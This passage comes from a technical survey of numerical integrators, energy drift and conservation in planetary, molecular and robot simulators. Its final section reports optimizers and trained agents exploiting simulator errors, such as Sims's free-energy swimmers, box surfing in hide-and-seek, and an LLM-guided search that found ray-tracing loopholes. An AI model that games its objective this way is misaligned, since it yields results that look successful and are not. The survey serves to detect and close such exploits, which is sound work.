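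Abbot, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Simple physics and integrators accurately reproduce Mercury instability statistics*, checked this with two new sets of 2,750 runs, using the Wisdom–Holman method without correctors. One set had a fixed step of 3.16 days, and the other halved the step whenever Mercury's orbit became too elongated for it. The instability rates in both sets were statistically consistent with Laskar and Gastineau's and with those from 1,600 earlier runs by Richard Zeebe. The rates rose from about one in a thousand after three billion years to one in a hundred after five. An older set with a step of 8.06 days had a significantly higher rate than most of the others for part of that time, which suggests that its step was too long.

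It is still unclear how short the step must be. *Stepsize errors in the N-body problem* (2021) warns that the step can resonate with the planets' periods and create chaos that the real system lacks. A cautious rule to avoid this would require steps of 0.23 days by the time Mercury can approach Venus. Abbot and colleagues got consistent statistics with a fixed step fourteen times longer. They suggest that most runs in which Mercury's eccentricity stays above 0.4 for long end in instability anyway, so the program need not follow the final approach accurately. They do not claim that other statistics would tolerate long steps equally well.

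The computation is now much faster. A program that Dagli and Rein published in 2026 simulates five billion years in 9.0 hours on one processor core, with 6-day steps and correctors. Hippke reduced the time to 52 minutes on 64 cores by computing different stretches of time in parallel and repeatedly correcting the points where they join.

### Small energy errors and wrong orbits

According to *Mercury's chaotic secular evolution as a subdiffusive process* (2023), rounding errors over ten billion years of 3.16-day steps change the total energy by about one part in a billion, but the size of an orbit by about one part in 100,000. Total energy is a poor guide to the orbit of Mercury, the planet most likely to become unstable. Jupiter has more than 5,000 times Mercury's mass, so Mercury barely affects the total.

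Rein and colleagues found a more serious problem in 20-million-year simulations with steps of 0.05 to 100 days. Correctors made the energy error a thousand times smaller but did not give more accurate rates for the slow rotation of the planets' elliptical orbits. These rates govern the solar system's long-term evolution.

The cause is the smaller error term, ε²h², which correctors leave in place. It hardly affects the energy, but it turns the ellipse slightly in the same direction on every orbit. The larger term is stronger at any moment, but its effect cancels over each orbit. In a test with a single planet, Rein and colleagues estimated that the smaller term would dominate after about a million orbits. Higher-order methods that remove the smaller term improved both the energy and the turning rates. With correctors, the energy error stopped shrinking at a step of about 8 days because rounding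 error dominated, but the turning rates kept improving at shorter steps, so choosing the step by energy alone would have made it too long.

Comparing symplectic integrators with other kinds is a valuable check on their accuracy. Zeebe (2017), in *Numerical Solutions for the orbital motion of the Solar System*, compared a symplectic run that took 5 hours to compute with a 4-month run of the Bulirsch–Stoer method, a general-purpose method that is not symplectic. The two agreed for about 63 million years of simulated time. Symplectic runs with different step sizes agreed with one another so closely, even when the steps were large, that Zeebe doubts whether such agreement is reliable evidence of accuracy.

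### Close encounters

The Wisdom–Holman splitting loses its advantage when two planets come close, because their pull on each other is no longer small. *QYMSYM* (2010) shows this in a simulation of the giant planets with fifty times their real masses. The energy error stayed bounded until Jupiter and Saturn had a close encounter, then jumped.

A very elongated orbit causes problems for the integrator even without an encounter. *Dynamical Chaos in the Wisdom-Holman Integrator* describes a body that orbits a central mass while a constant extra force acts on it. When the steps were too long to resolve the closest approach, the energy error wandered randomly instead of staying within a band. The computed body eventually escaped to infinity, although a real one would have stayed in orbit.

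Checking the energy error does not always reveal such failures in time. *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit despite chaotic behavior* (2015) reports ten symplectic runs that failed once Mercury's eccentricity reached 0.90 to 0.95, even with steps of a quarter of a day. The relative energy error soon exceeded 10⁻⁸ in five runs, but in the other five it at first stayed below that level even though the orbits were already diverging from those computed with the Bulirsch–Stoer method.

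Astronomers therefore use hybrid programs, which switch to another integrator or a shorter step during an encounter. Like other changes of step size, the switch can cause drift unless the program would make the same choice with time running backwards. *Switching integrators reversibly in the astrophysical N-body problem* (2023) tests this on the sun, Jupiter and a Saturn whose orbit has an eccentricity of 0.95, using steps six times shorter near the sun. The energy error was 27 times smaller with reversible switching than with ordinary switching. *TRACE* (2024) presents a time-reversible hybrid program for close encounters.

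Another option is to give up symplecticity and compute each step so accurately that little error remains, as IAS15 does with a high-order method, adaptive steps and compensated summation. In the 20-million-year tests by Rein and colleagues, IAS15 had a smaller energy error than any of the symplectic methods, and they used its results as the reference solution.

### Molecules

Loup Verlet used his method in 1967 to simulate 864 atoms of a simple liquid. Hairer and colleagues note that it has since become by far the most widely used integrator in molecular dynamics. Two standard packages, GROMACS and LAMMPS, use forms of it by default.

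A typical step is 1 femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), or 2 if SHAKE or a similar method holds the bonds to hydrogen atoms rigid. Otherwise those bonds vibrate with a period of about 10 femtoseconds, so a 1-femtosecond step is quite coarse. If such a bond is treated as an ideal spring, its energy as computed by Störmer–Verlet falls by up to 10 percent and recovers twice in every vibration, which follows from the method's exact invariant. The computed vibration is also 1.7 percent too fast.

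Chemists accept these errors because they want averages, such as a liquid's pressure or the rate at which its molecules spread. Nobody knows the starting position of every molecule in a real glass of water, so an exact path from one invented starting state would be little use. *The dark side of the forces* (Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti, 2024) explains why the averages stay accurate. In a well-designed simulation, the energy error only fluctuates, and the modified Hamiltonian keeps the statistics close to those of an exact integrator.

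Lasting energy drift often comes from the forces rather than the integrator. To save time, programs ignore the forces between distant atoms. If a force stops abruptly at the cut-off distance, atoms crossing that distance cause small energy errors, as bodies do when they enter or leave a contact spring. Programs reduce this drift by smoothly decreasing the force to zero.

### Thermostats

Many experiments take place at constant temperature, so the sample exchanges heat with its surroundings. A thermostat simulates this exchange by changing the atoms' velocities. A Langevin thermostat applies friction and random pushes to each atom, while a global thermostat adjusts all the velocities together to control the total kinetic energy.

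The program can check the power balance by subtracting the heat the thermostat supplied from the change in the system's energy. Any steady drift in the remainder comes from errors in the integrator or the forces.

A thermostat can also hide an error, because it removes surplus energy whatever its source. The simulation then appears correct to anyone who checks only the temperature. Stronger thermostats remove more surplus energy but disturb the motion more. In the water simulations of Bigi and colleagues, a Langevin thermostat with a time scale of 100 femtoseconds slowed the spreading of molecules by a factor of about 1.5, and one with a time scale of 10 femtoseconds slowed it by a factor of 5.

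### Learned forces without an energy

Neural networks can now predict the forces between atoms much faster than quantum-mechanical calculations can. The safer design is to predict the potential energy and differentiate it to get the forces. This makes each evaluation two to three times slower than predicting the forces directly, but directly predicted forces are generally not the gradient of any energy.

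For example, suppose a spring pulls a mass in a plane towards the origin with a force of 100r newtons at distance r, and the force model adds a sideways error of r newtons, always anticlockwise. If the mass circles anticlockwise, the error does 2πr² joules of work per revolution. For a 1 kg mass, this 1 percent error in the force adds 6.3 percent to its energy. If the mass circles clockwise, it loses energy instead. Neither a symplectic integrator nor a shorter step can prevent this, because the model's force does not come from an energy function. An optimizer could exploit the error by making the mass circle anticlockwise.

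Bigi and colleagues measured the effect in liquid water. They trained versions of PET, a neural network, to either derive forces from an energy or predict them directly. They also tested ORB, a general-purpose model that predicts forces directly. In simulations without a thermostat, the temperature fluctuated around its starting value when the forces came from an energy. With PET's direct forces, the water heated by about 7 trillion degrees per second. At that rate, water at room temperature would double its absolute temperature in about 40 picoseconds, or 40,000 typical time steps. With ORB, the water heated ten times faster, though ORB had not been trained on this water data.

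Thermostats only partly corrected the problem. The table gives the average temperature error in kelvins at a target of 300 K.

| Forces and thermostat | All atoms | Hydrogen | Oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| PET direct, weak Langevin | +12.8 | +11.2 | +16.2 |
| PET direct, strong Langevin | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| PET direct, global | +0.3 | −4.4 | +9.9 |
| ORB direct, global | +1.0 | +36.2 | −70 |
| PET from energy, global | +0.1 | −0.4 | +1.0 |

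With the global thermostat, ORB's average temperature is almost right, but the oxygen atoms are 106 degrees colder than the hydrogen atoms. Bigi and colleagues also tried adjusting the velocities to keep the total energy constant, which reduced the runaway heating but left large errors in the motion.

A model can score well on standard tests and still have this problem. *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction* (2025) reports that direct-force models led three major benchmarks but drifted significantly in energy during simulations. The paper recommends training a model on direct forces first, which is faster, and then fine-tuning it to derive forces from an energy. Bigi and colleagues support this approach and add a method for running the simulation, using direct forces at every step and correcting them with energy-based forces every eighth step.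 The results were almost indistinguishable from those of a fully energy-based simulation, and the run took about 20 percent longer than with direct forces alone. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) allows that direct forces may suit some tasks, such as relaxing a structure towards low energy, but notes that convergence is not guaranteed even there.

### How far this record applies to robots

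Planets and molecules are easier to simulate than robots because their forces are mostly smooth. In simulations spanning five billion years, Mercury ends up on a collision course in about one run in a hundred, whereas a walking robot's feet hit the ground every second. Robot trials are also short, so the energy gained in a single badly timed impact can matter more than slow drift.

A more important difference is that nothing in a simulation of planets or molecules selects for numerical errors. Abbot and colleagues varied Mercury's starting position in increments of 10 centimetres across their fixed-step runs, without favouring any outcome. If one starting state in a million produced a large false energy gain, it would hardly affect their statistics. An optimizer that tried a million robot controllers and kept the highest-scoring one could end up with the one that gained false energy.

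Chemists search for arrangements of atoms with low energy. When a model predicts forces directly, the search can follow a closed loop indefinitely, because the forces push it forwards at every point on the loop. In tests by Bigi and colleagues, an inaccurate direct-force model failed badly, while more accurate ones usually found a stable structure.

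## Robot simulators: integrators in use and measured drift

Most robot simulators use some form of semi-implicit Euler. For a spring, this method is symplectic and its energy error stays bounded. But robot simulators usually store joint angles and joint speeds, and in those variables the method is generally not symplectic.

### Integrators in current engines

MuJoCo, an open-source simulator that many robot-learning projects use, offers four integrators. MuJoCo's *Computation*, the chapter of its manual on algorithms, gives three of them as variants of a single formula. With M for the inertia matrix, a for the acceleration and D for a matrix of force derivatives with respect to velocity, the new velocity is

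V = v + h(M − hD)⁻¹Ma

The variants differ in what D contains. The default, Euler, includes only joint damping. For a free mass with friction c, this gives V = v/(1 + hc). At hc = 3, the mass keeps a quarter of its speed after one step, whereas treating the friction explicitly would quadruple its energy. The `implicitfast` option also includes the velocity terms of motors, and `implicit` adds the Coriolis and centripetal forces, which arise when connected parts rotate. The fourth integrator is fourth-order Runge–Kutta (RK4). MuJoCo's developers recommend `implicitfast` for most models.

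The table compares MuJoCo with four other engines. The details for Bullet and ODE come from SimBenchmark, a comparison of robot simulators by RSL, ETH Zurich. The details for DART come from SimBenchmark and DART's *Numerical Methods Primer*.

| Engine | Integrator | Coordinates | Contact | Gyroscopic torque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo 3.11.0 (July 2026) | Semi-implicit Euler by default, three options | Joint | Soft, convex | Explicit under Euler, implicit for free bodies under `implicitfast` and `implicit` |
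| PhysX, in Isaac Lab | Semi-implicit Euler with implicit joint drives | Joint or separate bodies | Iterative solver | A setting on each body |
| Bullet 2.88 | Semi-implicit Euler | Joint | Hard or soft | Implicit by default |
| DART | Semi-implicit Euler | Joint | Hard, by impulses | Explicit |
| ODE 0.15.2 (June 2017) | Semi-implicit Euler | Separate bodies | Hard or soft | Semi-implicit |

Isaac Lab's *Solver Comparison* describes the default contact solver in PhysX, NVIDIA's engine, and says that users usually have to retune a task when they change solvers. According to an answer in the forum thread *Damping of a Revolute Joint*, PhysX calculates a joint's drive torque from the position and velocity at the end of the step. For a springy joint, this is implicit Euler. The earlier spring with w = 10 and h = 0.01 seconds would therefore keep only 37 percent of its energy after one second,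 even with damping set to zero.

Newton is a newer open-source engine for graphics processors that can replace PhysX in the Isaac Sim simulator, according to NVIDIA's *Newton Physics Backend*. One of its several solvers is based on Moreau's contact method. Another runs MuJoCo Warp, a version of MuJoCo for NVIDIA processors that MuJoCo's developers officially released in February 2026. MJX, the version of MuJoCo for the JAX programming library, can also run MuJoCo Warp. According to Newton's *MuJoCo Integration*, Newton uses `implicitfast` by default instead of Euler because it is more stable on stiff systems. Brax, an older engine written in JAX, has solvers for both kinds of coordinates and can also run MJX.

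MuJoCo's contact model lacks the energy guarantee of Moreau's method. The proof of that guarantee requires the product of contact force and separation speed to be zero, and MuJoCo allows both to be positive at the same time. Its developers argue that this is realistic because a soft material still pushes while it springs back. But a real material returns only energy it absorbed earlier, and the model's equations do not enforce that limit by themselves.

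Users can also specify a model that adds energy, which no integrator can correct. MuJoCo has supported nonlinear damping laws since April 2026, but it does not check them for consistency. With a damping torque of v − ½v|v|, a joint turning at 3 radians per second receives 1.5 newton-metres in the direction of its motion, which adds energy at a rate of 4.5 watts.

### Why joint coordinates break symplecticity

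Take a crank that drives a linkage without any motor, spring or friction. Let q be the crank's angle, v its speed and m(q) the inertia felt at the crank, which changes as the linkage folds. The energy ½m(q)v² should stay constant. Semi-implicit Euler computes

V = v − ½h(m′/m)v²  
Q = q + hV

The momentum is m(q)v, so areas in the plane of position and momentum are m(q) times as large as in the plane of position and speed. Each step therefore multiplies the area of a small patch of states by

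[m(Q)/m(q)] · (1 − hm′v/m)

If the inertia is constant, this equals 1 and the method is symplectic. Otherwise the two factors cancel only to first order in h. Gravity and springs do not change the formula because their forces do not depend on v.

Suppose m(q) is 2 + cos q in kg m², h is 0.01 seconds and the crank passes 90 degrees at 5 radians per second. The step at that point shrinks areas by 0.09 percent. The simulation also loses energy. To leading order in h, the loss is 2.7 percent per revolution, which takes 1.2 seconds, and halving the step only halves the loss.

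Other mechanisms gain energy. MuJoCo's documentation includes a complicated pendulum that quickly diverges under Euler and `implicitfast`, loses energy under `implicit` and conserves energy well under RK4. The Newton simulator's documentation describes its joint-coordinate solver as using "symplectic Euler", but the name is accurate only for mechanisms with constant inertia. The solver's angular damping parameter defaults to 0.05. If this is a rate per second, a freely spinning body loses about 10 percent of its rotational energy every second, which would hide a small increase in spin.

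A symplectic version needs implicit equations when inertia depends on the pose, as Störmer–Verlet does. MuJoCo's developers give this as their reason for avoiding variational integrators. They formulate contact in continuous time instead, so they can use methods such as RK4 without the extra computation.

### Exact conservation for free bodies, added and withdrawn

MuJoCo briefly used an exactly conserving method in 2026. Version 3.7.0, released on 14 April, applied the implicit midpoint rule to the rotation of free bodies, as in the plate example (MuJoCo *Changelog*, 2026). This conserved kinetic energy to machine precision when no outside torque acted.

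Four weeks later, the developers restricted the method to `implicitfast` and disabled it in fluids. The method held external forces constant during each step, which added energy in fluids and during contact. Friction calculated from the old velocity can add energy in a similar way.

On 27 July, version 3.11.0 replaced the midpoint rule with an implicit treatment of the gyroscopic torque that also works with contacts and fluids. Tumbling bodies now lose some energy, and the developers recommend RK4 for models that need to conserve energy for a long time. The damping, which they call mild, depends on the spin. With a step of 0.002 seconds, the plate that turns at 10 radians per second around each axis would at first lose about 11 percent of its energy per second.

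At high enough spin speeds, a free body can gain kinetic energy without an applied force, although the documentation also states that this never happens. The documented formula takes a single Newton iteration, as does Catto's method for games, which multiplied the fast-spinning plate's energy by almost 24. At a step of 0.002 seconds, the plate would need a total spin of about 1,700 radians per second to produce the same gain. Few real robots have parts that spin so fast, but a simulated part without a speed limit could reach that speed.

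Version 3.7.0 also corrected the equations for loop joints, which connect two bodies outside the main chain of joints. Earlier versions left out the term that supplies the inward pull for circular motion, which in the pendulum example was the ẋ² + ẏ² in the rod's force. MuJoCo's developers report that adding it made mechanisms such as four-bar linkages much more stable.

### The 2015 comparison

In *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics*, Erez, Tassa and Todorov (2015) compared MuJoCo, which they developed, with Bullet, Havok, ODE and PhysX. They acknowledge the conflict of interest. They ran the same models in every engine with time steps from 1/64 of a millisecond to 32 milliseconds, and plotted accuracy against speed because any engine becomes more accurate when given more computing time.

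MuJoCo's RK4 conserved energy orders of magnitude better than semi-implicit Euler at the same computing speed on two models that should conserve energy. One was a flat chain of five links with frictionless hinges. The other was a humanoid floating without gravity, with its motors, joint limits and self-contacts switched off.

RK4 lost this advantage when there was contact. It was no more accurate than Euler in tests with a falling humanoid, a pile of capsules and a robot hand holding an object. In the hand test, the largest step at which the hand kept hold of the object was 16 ms in MuJoCo with either integrator, 2 ms in PhysX, 1/4 ms in ODE and 1/32 ms in Bullet. Every engine held the object when the steps were small enough, so the failures at larger steps came from the numerical method, not the model.

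At the time, Havok and PhysX ignored Coriolis forces, and Erez and colleagues judged both unsuitable for work that needed accuracy. ODE conserved the humanoid's angular momentum very well even though it used Euler steps, probably because it treated Coriolis forces semi-implicitly with Lacoursière's method.

Engines that store each body separately conserved linear momentum better than even RK4, and they became more accurate with larger steps. Their only remaining error is probably rounding, and larger steps mean fewer roundings. In joint coordinates, total momentum depends on sines and cosines of the joint angles, which a finite step does not follow exactly.

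This error can move a robot. Suppose a 9 kg cart on a frictionless rail carries a 1 kg weight on a light arm half a metre long. A motor swings the arm horizontally, and θ is its angle, from −90 degrees when it points backwards along the rail to +90 degrees when it points forwards. Let b be the weight's mass times the arm's length, here 0.5 kg m. If the arm's turning rate changes from ω to Ω and its angle from θ to Θ, a semi-implicit Euler step in joint coordinates changes the total momentum along the rail by

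b[Ω(cos Θ − cos θ) + hω² sin θ]

The exact change in momentum is zero. Over all the steps, including those that start and stop the arm, a forward swing at a steady rate ω adds bhω², and a backward swing at the same rate removes the same amount. With h = 0.01 seconds, a forward swing at 10 radians per second adds 0.5 kg m/s, but a slow return at 1 radian per second removes only 0.005 kg m/s. The cart therefore gains 5 centimetres per second of forward speed in each cycle of about 3.5 seconds, although nothing outside has pushed it. Halving the step halves this gain. An engine that stores the cart and the weight separately applies equal and opposite joint forces to them, so the cart would end at rest.

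### Tests on a quadruped

SimBenchmark tested ANYmal, a four-legged robot with 18 degrees of freedom, in MuJoCo, Bullet, ODE, DART and RaiSim. The ETH researchers who ran the tests disclose that they also develop RaiSim. They set all artificial damping and error correction to zero. For the *ANYmal energy test*, they also switched off contacts, joint limits and motors and dropped the robot through the air. The *ANYmal momentum test* measured linear momentum through frictionless collisions. The table gives the researchers' ratings, which reflect both speed and accuracy.

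| Engine | Energy | Momentum |
|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo 1.5.0, RK4 | 5 | 4 |
| RaiSim | 4 | 3 |
| MuJoCo 1.5.0, Euler | 3 | 2 |
| Bullet 2.88 | 3 | 2 |
| ODE 0.15.2 | 2 | 5 |
| DART 6.4.0 | 1 | 1 |

The ratings match Erez and colleagues' two main findings, that RK4 conserves energy best in smooth motion and that an engine that stores bodies separately conserves momentum best. ODE was also very slow on this robot. In the energy test, RaiSim ran about 5 to 7 times as fast as Bullet, DART and MuJoCo with Euler, and 10 times as fast as MuJoCo with RK4.

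The researchers credit RaiSim's result to a midpoint version of Euler, but a drop test may overstate how well such a method conserves energy. In free fall, semi-implicit Euler loses energy as fast as the quadrotor equations of Teng and colleagues gained it. For a 30 kg robot and a step of 0.01 seconds, the loss is about 14 joules per second. Moving the robot with the mean of its old and new velocities instead keeps the energy of a straight fall exactly constant at any step size. A high score for energy in a drop test therefore does not show that a method handles swinging legs well.

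With contacts switched on, some simulations gained energy. In SimBenchmark's *Bouncing test*, bodies collided elastically, so their energy should have stayed constant, but it slowly rose in the engines tested. The researchers attribute this to errors in the contact impulses. They left MuJoCo out because its soft contacts do not let the user set how elastic a collision is.

### What has changed since these tests

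Both comparisons are too old to rank current engines. PhysX now has a setting for gyroscopic forces, and MuJoCo changed its RK4 integrator in September 2025. Before then, MuJoCo's contact solver carried information over between the stages of an RK4 step, which sped up the solution but made the integration inconsistent. RK4 results with contact from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

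Newer evidence about PhysX is mostly anecdotal. In the forum post *Conservation of angular momentum issue in Isaac Sim and Isaac Labs*, a user describes a weightless quadruped with closed loops in its legs, which starts at rest, moves its legs quickly and then stops them. A real robot could turn this way, as a falling cat does, but it would have to stop turning when its legs stopped. In the user's simulations, about 60 percent of the robots ended with a spin below 2 degrees per second, and 30 percent with a spin of 2 to 5. No one appears to have independently confirmed the report, so the cause could be an error in the user's model rather than PhysX.

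### What structure costs

Dojo, which Taylor Howell, Simon Le Cleac'h and colleagues introduced in 2022, is the main robot simulator built on a variational integrator. It stores bodies separately and solves for hard contacts together with the motion. Its developers designed it to stay stable over a wide range of step sizes. Users can loosen the contact conditions to get smoother derivatives for an optimizer, with the same side effect as in contact-implicit planning. Drake, a simulator for robot design and control, can either use fixed steps with a convex contact solver or adjust the step automatically to keep the estimated error below a set limit. Limiting the error this way does not preserve energy or symplecticity.

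Part of the computation time of a simulator like Dojo comes from storing bodies separately. The table shows the speeds Erez and colleagues measured, in thousands of steps per second, for MuJoCo (with Euler), which uses joint coordinates, and for ODE, which does not.

| Model | MuJoCo | ODE |
|---|---|---|
| Five-link chain | 243.2 | 36 |
| Humanoid | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| Robot hand holding an object | 6.5 | 6 |
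| 27 loose capsules | 3.6 | 23.7 |

Simulating the chain was almost seven times faster in joint coordinates. This advantage nearly disappeared for a hand making many contacts, and joint coordinates were slower for loose objects. The engines also differ in other ways, so these ratios are only a rough guide to the effect of the coordinates.

The rest of the computation comes from the equation solver. MuJoCo's `implicit` option solves one linear system per step for the smooth forces, while a variational integrator repeats such a solve until its nonlinear equation converges. If that takes three rounds, its steps must be about three times as long to keep the total computation equal. RK4 also takes a lot of computation, because MuJoCo evaluates the whole dynamics several times per step, including any feedback controller inside the simulation. For systems that conserve energy, though, MuJoCo's developers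 found RK4 better than the single-step methods, even when the single-step methods used steps four times shorter to match RK4's total computation.

A variational simulator can therefore make up for its extra computation mainly by taking longer steps. Brüdigam and colleagues saw a clear benefit in energy behavior with steps of 0.01 seconds and almost none with steps of 0.001 seconds. Contacts also limit the step size, because longer steps make contact timing less exact. It remains unclear whether a variational simulator can take long enough steps on a walking robot to offset the extra computation.

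### Why the length of a test matters

As with the heavy top, which integrator performs better can depend on how long the test runs. On the spring, RK4 needs four force calculations per step and Störmer–Verlet needs one, so a fair comparison gives RK4 steps four times as long. Störmer–Verlet's energy error reaches at most h²w²/4 and then shrinks again. RK4 loses a fraction of about h⁶w⁶/72 of the energy at every step, and these losses add up.

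| Störmer–Verlet step, w = 10 | RK4 step | Largest Störmer–Verlet energy error | Time until RK4 has lost as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 0.04 s | 0.25 percent | 1.8 seconds |
| 0.001 s | 0.004 s | 0.0025 percent | 29 minutes |

With steps ten times shorter, a simulation must cover about a thousand times more simulated time before the symplectic method outperforms RK4. RK4 will therefore do better in a benchmark that simulates a robot for ten seconds with millisecond steps, while the symplectic method will do better in one that runs for hours. We can't infer much from either result about a robot in contact with the ground, because both methods depend on smooth motion and contact interrupts it.

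Training a robot controller can take billions of simulated steps, but these are split into short trials, and drift cannot build up from one trial to the next. An optimizer therefore has little to exploit in a slow drift like RK4's on the spring. It has more to exploit in the swinging arm, which can set its cart rolling within the first second of a trial.

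## Reported exploits, and which of them these methods would close

The clearest reported case of an optimizer exploiting an integrator comes from Karl Sims's evolved swimmers. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, reports that his simulator at first used a simple Euler method, which worked well for ordinary motion but built up errors when parts moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, which gave them free energy and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

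### Evolved creatures

It is unclear from the anecdote which force produced the swimmers' energy. It may have been a spring-like force, such as the one that pushed a joint back from its limit. Small parts have little mass, so such a force makes them oscillate at a high frequency w, where explicit Euler adds energy fastest. Semi-implicit Euler would have prevented this gain as long as the time step was within its stability limit.

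The other candidate is the water drag, which Sims made proportional to a surface's area and speed. Halving the size of a body part cuts its area to a quarter but its mass to an eighth, so drag changes its velocity twice as strongly. If the time step is too long for such strong drag, an explicit calculation adds energy, as in the earlier friction example. A symplectic method would not prevent this, but a method with an exact power balance would, because its drag would always remove energy.

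Sims's 1994 simulator used an adaptive Runge–Kutta–Fehlberg method, presumably as the repair. The method is not structure-preserving. On an undamped spring, Fehlberg's usual fourth-order formula multiplies the energy by about 1 + h⁶w⁶/187 per step. At hw = 0.1, the gain is about five parts in a billion, compared with 1 percent for explicit Euler. The repair would therefore have made the exploit nearly useless for slow motion, but would not have removed its cause.

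Sims's jumpers exploited a different fault, an error in the collision code that threw a creature into the air if it struck the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way. According to a second-hand account, other creatures moved by hitting themselves with paddle-like limbs, which worked because the simulator did not conserve momentum properly. Changing the integrator would not have fixed either fault, but equal and opposite contact impulses would have stopped the paddlers.

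Nick Cheney's evolved soft robots exploited both the step size and the ground contact. To save computation, the simulator estimated how stable each robot was and used larger time steps for robots with fewer cells. Robots evolved to have only a few cells, so they were simulated with large steps. Their lowest cells could then sink into the ground between steps before the simulator detected the collision, and the corrective force pushed them out with extra energy. This made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

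The most energy a robot can gain from a bounce on a penalty spring grows with the square of the time step, so a robot that triples its time step can gain up to nine times as much per bounce. Cheney and colleagues increased the damping at the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed the step-size rule. An energy-exact contact force would have been a more direct remedy, because the ground could have returned no more energy than a cell lost in pressing into it.

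In *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, Taylor and Massey describe a failure of the constraint solver. In 1999 and 2000 they repeated Sims's work with a commercial physics engine, usually with a step of 0.05 seconds. Although they limited the joint forces, some creatures evolved movements too violent for the engine. The solver did not converge, the integrator produced wrong velocities, and the body parts flew apart. Taylor and Massey counted the engine's warnings and stopped simulating any creature that caused too many. They expected evolutionary searches to run into such weaknesses "almost inevitably" with any engine. An implicit structure-preserving method could fail in the same way unless the program rejected steps on which the solver had not converged.

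### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. The hiders built shelters from boxes, and the seekers used ramps to climb over the walls until the hiders learned to lock the ramps far away. After 380 million episodes, the seekers had learned to get in by climbing onto a box, gripping it and "surfing" it to the shelter.

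Box surfing worked because an agent could apply a force to itself whether or not it was touching the ground. A real person standing on a box can push forward only by pushing the box backward, so if they grip the box, the two forces cancel and the box stays put. The simulated agent moved without pushing on anything. Its force was external to the simulated system and supplied energy and momentum, so even an exact account of both would have balanced. Applying an equal and opposite force to whatever the agent is standing on would fix this. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built their shelter.

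The agents also found errors in how the simulator handled contact. Dharna and colleagues report that hiders removed ramps from the game by pushing them into a corner at the right angle, which made the ramps pass through the wall. Packt Hub's summary of OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* describes a related trick, in which seekers could launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Removing the ramps required only that the simulator fail to keep bodies apart, not that it create energy. The launch may have used energy created by the contact calculation, but its exact cause is unclear.

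Hiders also learned to take a box or wall and run away with it forever. The researchers enclosed the area and penalized agents that strayed too far. Running away broke no physical law, so a more accurate physics simulation would not have prevented it.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

In March 2026, a student's evolved soft robot flew off the ground by exploiting a bug in the physics simulation, according to *EC surprising us again* (2026), a blog post by the student's supervisor. The graph of scores had looked as expected, rising over the generations and then levelling off, but a video requested by the supervisor showed the robot flying. The post does not identify the bug, so we cannot tell whether a better integrator would have helped. Comparing the robot's energy with the work done by its actuators might have revealed the problem without a video.

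Contact timing can also distort the score that an optimizer uses. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) examines MJX at its default step of 0.002 seconds. In its contact test, the loss (the quantity an optimizer tries to reduce) oscillates rapidly instead of changing smoothly. According to the paper, steps small enough to prevent this would take too much computation and memory to be practical. An optimizer can settle in one of the numerical dips, although the real motion has no optimum there. Integration error can affect a result this way, but this is not a documented exploit.

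*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) is the most detailed recent investigation of robots that lost points because of a simulator error. Zhou, Wu and colleagues tested robot control models on several benchmarks. In one episode, a robot correctly placed a can in a basket and let go. Within one physics step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, and it flew out. The can's mass in the benchmark is 10 grams, so its kinetic energy rose from 0.0002 to 2.4 joules with no part of the robot touching it.

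Zhou and colleagues traced the ejections to collision detection in PhysX. A fixed threshold made the engine treat small triangles in its distance calculation as degenerate, so it calculated false overlaps between the can and the thin basket wall. The median false overlap was 21.5 millimetres. In the cases they traced, the surfaces were actually a median of 15 millimetres apart. PhysX then removed the whole overlap in one 4-millisecond step, which requires a speed of about 5.4 metres per second.

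To test the causes separately, they placed the can in the basket in 300 slightly different positions, without a robot.

| Setting | Cans thrown out | Exit speed |
|---|---|---|
| PhysX, benchmark settings | 91 percent | 8.77 m/s |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90 percent | 16.78 m/s |
| PhysX, separation speed limited to 1 m/s | 65 percent | 1.36 m/s |
| PhysX, separation speed limited to 0.1 m/s | 0 percent | 0.14 m/s |
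| MuJoCo, default contacts | 5 percent | 0.56 m/s |

Running more solver iterations nearly doubled the exit speed, because the extra iterations brought the engine closer to the solution of the wrong problem. Correcting the threshold worked better. In the benchmark's scripted demonstrations, it reduced the number of episodes with a false ejection from 18 to 1 on one task and from 6 to 0 on another.

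Nobody had optimized these robots to produce the error, and it usually lowered their scores. But 19 of one model's successful episodes contained an ejection, and a can thrown out of the basket sometimes landed back in it. An optimizer trained on the same benchmark could learn to make such landings happen more often.

Two other cases from 2026 do not involve integrating motion. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026), a language model rewrote programs that design solar panel structures. The search first produced designs about four times as efficient as a flat panel, but some of their panels floated in the air. After a patch required every panel to connect to the ground, the search found slivers less than a millimetre wide and stacks of overlapping panels. The ray-tracing program missed their shadows, so several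 panels could collect the same light. The researchers added further constraints. A check that the structure absorbs no more light than enters it, the optical equivalent of a power balance, would have exposed the second exploit but not the floating panels.

The other case involves a simulator that is itself a neural network. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes rebuilt versions of such a simulator, trained on 10,000 recorded moments of walking with no falls. For walking controllers trained inside them, the simulators predicted a fall in at most 0.2 percent of 512 episodes, but the same controllers fell in all 80 episodes in a physics simulator. Training had led the controllers to movements far from the recorded data, where the network's predictions were wrong in their favour. An energy-conserving network could make the same mistake, because both falling and staying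 upright are consistent with conservation of energy.

### Which methods would have helped

The last three columns of the table are inferences from what each kind of method guarantees. Nobody appears to have rerun these cases with a different integrator to check. "Passive contact" means a contact method that cannot add energy, such as Moreau's method without rebound.

| Case | Error used | Repair | Symplectic method | Exact power balance | Passive contact |
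|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's swimmers | Euler error in fast motion | Probably an adaptive Runge–Kutta method | For spring-like forces, not drag | Yes | No |
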